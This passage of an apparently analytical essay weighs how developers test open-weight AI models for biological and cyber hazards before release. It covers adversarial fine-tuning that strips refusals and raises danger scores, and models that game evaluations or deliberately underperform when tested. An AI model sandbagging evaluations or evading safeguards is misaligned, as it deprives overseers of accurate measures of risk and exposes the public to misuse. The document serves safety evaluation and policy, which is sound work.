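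The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made the hands-on work look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both correct and incorrect materials, then used the incorrect ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 successes out of 29 is a rate of 41%.

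Of the 44 people who seemed to have failed at the bench, 27 had already made faulty choices that ruled out success, often after faulty advice from a model. Practical skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices also failed. Bad advice can't fully explain the null result on this task either, because the internet-only group had no access to models and did only slightly better.

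Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and that they handle badly written prompts much better than the older models did. Both changes should help novices more than experts. The team expects that a new trial could find a larger effect. I think that is likely, though no one knows how large it would be.

### Evidence about 2026 models

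As of early December 2026, no published trial of this kind appears to have tested 2026 models, though Active Site plans to repeat its study. The models in these trials are usually out of date by the time the results are published. Active Site's first study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and METR notes that four new leading models came out while it was running.

Newer benchmarks are meant to resemble laboratory work more closely without requiring a trial. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests AI agents on 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents were given the evidence that the scientists had at the time and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria, which came from what the laboratory had decided. A laboratory's decision isn't always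 the only good one, so the agents may have lost some marks unfairly.

The agents usually interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint showed that they had the relevant knowledge. This is a latent capability in the sense used for the password-locked models, but a novice wouldn't know which hint to give. The result also means that a model can answer an exam question correctly but fail to use the same fact when nobody asks about it.

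OpenAI's November 2026 *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built from charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Trained scientists seem to face the same limits. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

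### What a few more points are worth

The laboratory trial compared novices who had access to several leading models with novices who had none. Fine-tuning a model that novices already have would normally make a much smaller difference than giving them access to models in the first place. One of the models in the trial was o3, and OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 or lower on OpenAI's written biology tests. If access to o3 and the other models had at most a modest effect on novices, a few more points on a written test would probably have added little to what a novice could do with an open-weight model of that generation.

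This inference gets weaker as models improve. A correct answer at a decisive step can matter more than many points elsewhere, and the mistakes Rodriguez and colleagues describe were at such a step.

Even a large effect in a laboratory would not increase risk by the same proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future version of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement about something nobody has observed, but it suggests that the forecasters expect other obstacles to remain after the laboratory work.

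Computer attacks require no laboratory work, and a model can often carry them out itself. A score on practical tasks therefore measures something much closer to the dangerous ability, although a practice network may be easier to attack than a well-defended one.

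## What this means for hazard tests of open-weight models

The argument about easy examples depends on five claims: that models hold expert knowledge they don't ordinarily show, that easy examples bring it out, that this also happens in hazardous fields, that developers' pre-release tests miss it, and that higher scores mean more harm. If all five are true, ordinary hazard tests understate what an open-weight model could do for a low-resource adversary.

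### The argument, one claim at a time

Some models clearly have more knowledge than their answers show. In the experiments by Taylor and colleagues, a model with no deliberately hidden capabilities gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions after training on a single demonstration. But training can only bring out what a model has learned, and the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data had learned very little about biological threats.

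Easy examples sometimes bring out this knowledge. High-school questions raised the largest Llama-2 model's college scores about as much as college questions did. But Kordi and colleagues found that fine-tuning instruction-tuned models mainly improved their answers to questions about as hard as those in the training data.

Kaunismaa and colleagues reported in January 2026 that training open-weight models on seemingly harmless material from a related field made up part of their shortfall on hazardous chemistry tasks.

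Developers' tests probably miss something, because Casper and colleagues point out that most technical reports on frontier open-weight models include no results from tests in which evaluators modified the model. However, a developer can easily reproduce the gains that require the fewest resources. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in gpt-oss's biology scores to removing the model's refusals and giving it a web browser.

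Higher scores are most worrying in computer security, where a model that breaks into a practice network has done much of what a real attack requires. The link between scores and real-world harm is weaker in biology, since access to leading models did not significantly change how many novices finished the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial.

An argument that depends on five claims is easy to overrate. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true and the claims were independent, there would be only about a 33% chance that all five were true. But the claims are not independent, because a model that answers hard questions better after training on easy ones probably had the knowledge already. Evidence for easy-to-hard generalization is therefore also evidence for latent knowledge. The claims may also be true of one field or model and false of another.

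A developer deciding how to test a model doesn't need all five. Even if easy examples bring out expert knowledge poorly, an adversary might succeed with a few good demonstrations, or download a version that someone else has trained. The developer needs to know whether fine-tuning adds any ability that cheaper tests miss, and whether that ability makes harm more likely. It can measure the first on its own model without knowing whether easy examples work in general.

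### Four levels of testing

A developer can test the released model, a version that doesn't refuse requests, a lightly fine-tuned version, or an expensively fine-tuned one. Light fine-tuning is what a low-resource adversary could manage. Expensive fine-tuning is something like OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, which assumed an adversary with a seven-figure budget.

The scores below are invented. Suppose the developer has decided that a model scoring 60 or more on a hazard test is too dangerous to release.

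| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As released | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Without refusals | 45 | 66 | 45 | 45 |
| After light fine-tuning | 48 | 70 | 64 | 52 |
| After costly fine-tuning | 51 | 74 | 70 | 68 |

All four models look equally safe as released, because the test mostly measures how often they refuse. This problem may get worse as models grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous ability more when the model is larger.

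Testing without refusals identifies Model B, and its developer can stop there, because more training might raise the score but wouldn't change the decision. The other three models still have identical scores. A developer who stopped at this level would release all of them, although C crosses the threshold after light fine-tuning and D after costly fine-tuning.

A high score can therefore show early that a model is dangerous, but a low score doesn't rule out that a stronger test would find more. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) asks how anyone can know when the risks of open release are too high if evaluations are better at identifying danger than at providing assurance of safety. Model A is the difficult case because its developer has run every test and still can't rule out a higher score.

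Fine-tuning also helps check for models that do badly on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that held back during a test would look like Model C, scoring modestly until somebody trained it.

A threshold such as 60 is also hard to set. Shah and colleagues point out that capability thresholds are often abstract. A developer might worry about a model that "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm, but someone has to decide what "meaningfully" means before turning it into a score. If the right threshold were 70, Model D would be safe to release and Model C would be exactly at the threshold.

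### Which adversary the developer has in mind

Releasing Model D is a mistake only if someone capable of costly fine-tuning might misuse it or pass it on. A low-resource adversary working alone would reach a score of about 52. A developer who considered only such adversaries could reasonably stop testing after light fine-tuning and release the model.

It is hard to consider only such people when the weights are public. Tse and colleagues note that an open release exposes a model to every kind of actor at once, and that a professional team can modify it and publish the result for ordinary users to download. If a team did this to Model D, anyone able to run the modified version would have a model that scores 68.

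Tse and colleagues also make a point that favours release. They expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the risk that someone will repurpose a frontier model for harm, because the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. An amateur who can lightly fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters may be unable to do the same with one that has 3 trillion. The developer of a very large model might therefore learn more about near-term risk from the resource-intensive test than from the light one.

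The reasoning behind OpenAI's test of gpt-oss implies that an expensive test can remove the need for a separate test for a weaker adversary. If a skilled team can't get Model A past 51, an amateur probably can't get it to 60.

The inference assumes that the skilled team did at least as well as the amateur would have. But a team could spend a million dollars on an unsuitable method and do worse than an amateur who chose a better one. Casper and colleagues write that the results of tampering tests are sensitive to the training settings and to how evaluators try to bring out the ability, and that a safeguard can withstand one kind of tampering and fail against another.

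There are also far more amateurs than skilled teams. Suppose a skilled team has a 30% chance of finding a way to get Model A past the threshold, and each amateur has only a 2% chance. If 100 amateurs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Real amateurs would mostly follow the same published instructions, so their attempts wouldn't be independent and the true figure would be lower. But only one person needs to succeed if they share the result. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues.

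Developers can allow for some of this with safety buffers, which set off an alarm before a model reaches the threshold. Shah and colleagues propose them mainly because developers can't run evaluations constantly, but a buffer also guards against a test that failed to bring out everything the model can do. With a buffer of 10 points, the alarm would go off at 50, and Model A's 51 would be enough to stop its release. That would prevent a mistake if a better team could have reached 60, but if 51 really was the model's limit, the developer would have withheld a harmless model, and the scores alone can't show which is true.

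### When a sound result goes out of date

A hazard test measures what evaluators could do with the methods, data and prices of the time. When these change, the developer of a hosted model can test again and add protections if necessary, but the developer of an open-weight model has to judge before release how well the model will resist methods that nobody has invented yet.

Better tools can greatly raise a model's test scores. In 2024, Glazunov and Brand improved performance on a computer security benchmark by up to 20 times with techniques that included letting models use tools and reason step by step. A developer relying on the earlier scores could have underestimated a model by that factor. Shah and colleagues cite this result to warn that a developer who releases a model widely without much elicitation may later discover that it needed stronger safeguards.

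Data can also become available suddenly. WMDP and its accompanying datasets were expensive to make, but anyone can now use them without that expense. If a company, university or hobbyist published a comparable set of expert examples in a hazardous field, even the weakest adversaries could use it, and a test that assumed they had no such data would be out of date.

The effect of falling prices is more gradual. Suppose the costly fine-tuning of Model D takes $1 million of computing and a low-resource adversary has $1,000. If the price of that training halves every year, the adversary will be able to afford it in about ten years. If the price falls tenfold every year, it will take three.

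A costly test can be useful even to a developer who worries only about amateurs, because it gives a forecast of what they may be able to do later, when computing is cheaper. The forecast is very rough, since cheaper computing doesn't supply expert data or the skill to use it. It also matters less if people will have stopped using the model by then.

A model that is too dangerous to release one year could also become acceptable the next. By the time an amateur could afford to train Model D to score 68, other downloadable models might score 80 without further training, and D would add nothing to what people could already do. Tse and colleagues argue that the right threshold also depends on a society's resilience, including how quickly organisations fix security flaws and whether companies that make DNA to order check what their customers ask for.

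Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test again after any material change to a model's training data, later training stages, architecture, tool use or release method. Developers make most of these changes themselves. But a new public dataset or a cheaper fine-tuning method could matter just as much, and the developer might not hear about it. A second test after release could still give defenders a warning and hosting sites a reason to remove copies, and it could inform the decision about the next model.

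Some developers express their safety buffer in months, to give themselves time to prepare protections before a model reaches the threshold. This makes sense for a hosted model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't add protections to copies people have already downloaded. The buffer would have to last as long as anyone had a reason to misuse the model.

### What developers have reported

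Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They worry that the lack of common tests could lead developers to miss dangerous abilities and encourage them to add superficial safeguards that look good in an ordinary evaluation. A model that refuses every harmful request would do very well in such an evaluation, even if a few minutes of fine-tuning removed the refusals.

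Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar test of two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to bring out their worst-case capabilities. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company says that neither model is among the most capable at the frontier, so these tests are compatible with what Casper and colleagues wrote.

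For Thinking Machines Lab, finding that its models were no more capable than their rivals was not enough. It also considered whether its models' ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of running and customising them, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

A newer release shows how hard it can be to compare safety results. In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI introduced Beam, an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters that the company says advances the Western open-weight frontier. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers biological, chemical and cyber risks, and the security companies Gray Swan and Irregular tested the model before release. The main safety result in the report's summary is that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are useful to people who run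 Beam unmodified, but Wallace and colleagues' objection to refusal rates applies here too.

### What official and industry guidance asks for

Recent guidance largely agrees that developers of capable open-weight models should test them after adversarial fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues call such worst-case evaluations "a necessary step". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) includes performance after adversarial fine-tuning among the things to evaluate before release. Bengio and colleagues avoid specific policy recommendations in their report, but they write that developers should run both the established tests and additional ones before releasing open-weight models, because bad actors can fine-tune the models.

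More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. For open-weight models, their list includes testing for worst-case misuse before release, including by deliberately retraining the models to be harmful. They acknowledge that such tests are uncommon and that it is still unclear how to estimate a model's worst case rigorously.

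Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, such as fine-tuning, and their efforts should at least match what realistic misusers could do. They should also have safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model.

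Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a similar standard, that tests should bring out the capabilities a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of work. They concede that this gives no clear stopping point, because a model's performance can always be improved. They think that trying to outdo any likely adversary is probably too conservative and a poor way for a developer to spend effort on safety. They leave open how much effort is right.

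Matching the adversary is a clearer standard for hosted models than for open-weight ones. The host can restrict who fine-tunes a model and watch what they do, so it has some idea of whom to match. Anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights, so the relevant adversary is the most capable one with a serious interest in misusing it. Matching that adversary probably requires a costly test whenever the stakes are high, which makes the remark about excessive caution less reassuring than it would be for a company that keeps its weights private.

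Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for an open-weight model that exceeds the best closed models, standardised tests for one that equals them, and simplified tests for one well below them. They also divide models into three zones. A model in the green zone can have a full open release, but only if the risks from both the original and maliciously fine-tuned versions are acceptable. A model in the yellow zone gets a restricted or staged release, and the developer suspends the release of a model in the red zone.

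Adjusting the tests to the frontier saves a lot of work, but the frontier moves, so a model well below the best closed models in 2027 could still be more capable than models that developers considered dangerous in 2025. Comparing it with closed models could also misrepresent its marginal risk, because the hosts of closed models can monitor users and block requests. For an adversary whom those hosts would stop, a better comparison is with the best model that adversary could already download. A fixed threshold for dangerous ability avoids the problem of a moving frontier, and Tse and colleagues use such red lines alongside their comparison with the frontier.

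Outsiders also need a way to check the results. OpenAI never told METR what score would have counted as High, and companies have commercial and security reasons to keep details of their tests private. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, to show that a particular model completed a specified evaluation with a stated result, without revealing the model's weights or training data. The proof could not show that the model lacks hazardous abilities or make a weak test better, and producing one for a large model still takes a lot of computation.

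### The case against testing every model to the limit

Expensive tests are hardest on the people who benefit most from open release. A seven-figure fine-tuning test could easily cost a university or small company more than the model did. Even a well-funded developer can't test every combination of data, settings and methods. Casper and colleagues write that exhaustive testing would take too much compute, and that researchers don't yet know which attacks a good test needs and which are redundant. Money for a tenth variation of the same attack might be better spent on a different kind of test or on better defences.

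Fine-tuning tests can also raise false alarms. A model may do well because it saw similar questions during pre-training, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns can inflate its apparent ability. Fine-tuning the model on questions in the same style as the test makes this worse, because its score may rise much faster than its usefulness to an adversary. OpenAI made its training closer to ProtocolQA at METR's request, which was sensible for finding the highest possible score. But if gpt-oss had then passed, outsiders would have had some reason to question how much of the result would carry over to other laboratory problems.

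When few models are dangerous, a larger share of a test's alarms are false. Suppose 5 of every 100 open-weight models are too dangerous to release, and a test correctly flags 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. For every 100 models, it will raise 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about two thirds of the models it flags will be harmless. A stricter test might catch the remaining dangerous models, but it would probably flag more harmless ones too.

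The tests themselves carry some risk. A successful expensive test creates a dangerous model, and perhaps a set of expert training data, that could be stolen. Bengio and colleagues report that security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers, though they knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. A developer with poor security might reduce risk more by running a modest test than an expensive one.

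Withholding a harmless model also deprives people of its benefits. Security teams can run open-weight models on their own machines to look for flaws and respond to attacks, without relying on an outside company. Hospitals and other organisations can use them without sending sensitive data elsewhere. Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, and most of what researchers know about easy-to-hard generalization comes from open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen.

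Developers have to weigh these drawbacks against how much easier it is to correct a false alarm than a missed danger. As Tse and colleagues point out, a company can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are out. A developer who withholds a harmless model loses time but can release it once better evidence arrives. That is a good reason to accept more false alarms for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The reason is weaker when the delay is long, because defenders may need the model now and a year-old model may be of little use to anyone.

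Developers also have options that fall between withholding a model and publishing it. Thinking Machines Lab proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, starting with forms of access that the developer can monitor or limit to vetted users. It adds that the steps must follow one another quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant.

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer could let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own machines. Casper and colleagues note that a developer doing this would typically not want to restrict the training data, because it would want to see realistic misuse. The trial would show what happens when many different people lightly fine-tune the model, which no single evaluation team can reproduce. But a serious adversary who expected the weights to become public could wait for them, so a trial without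 incidents would be weak evidence about the people the developer most needs to worry about.
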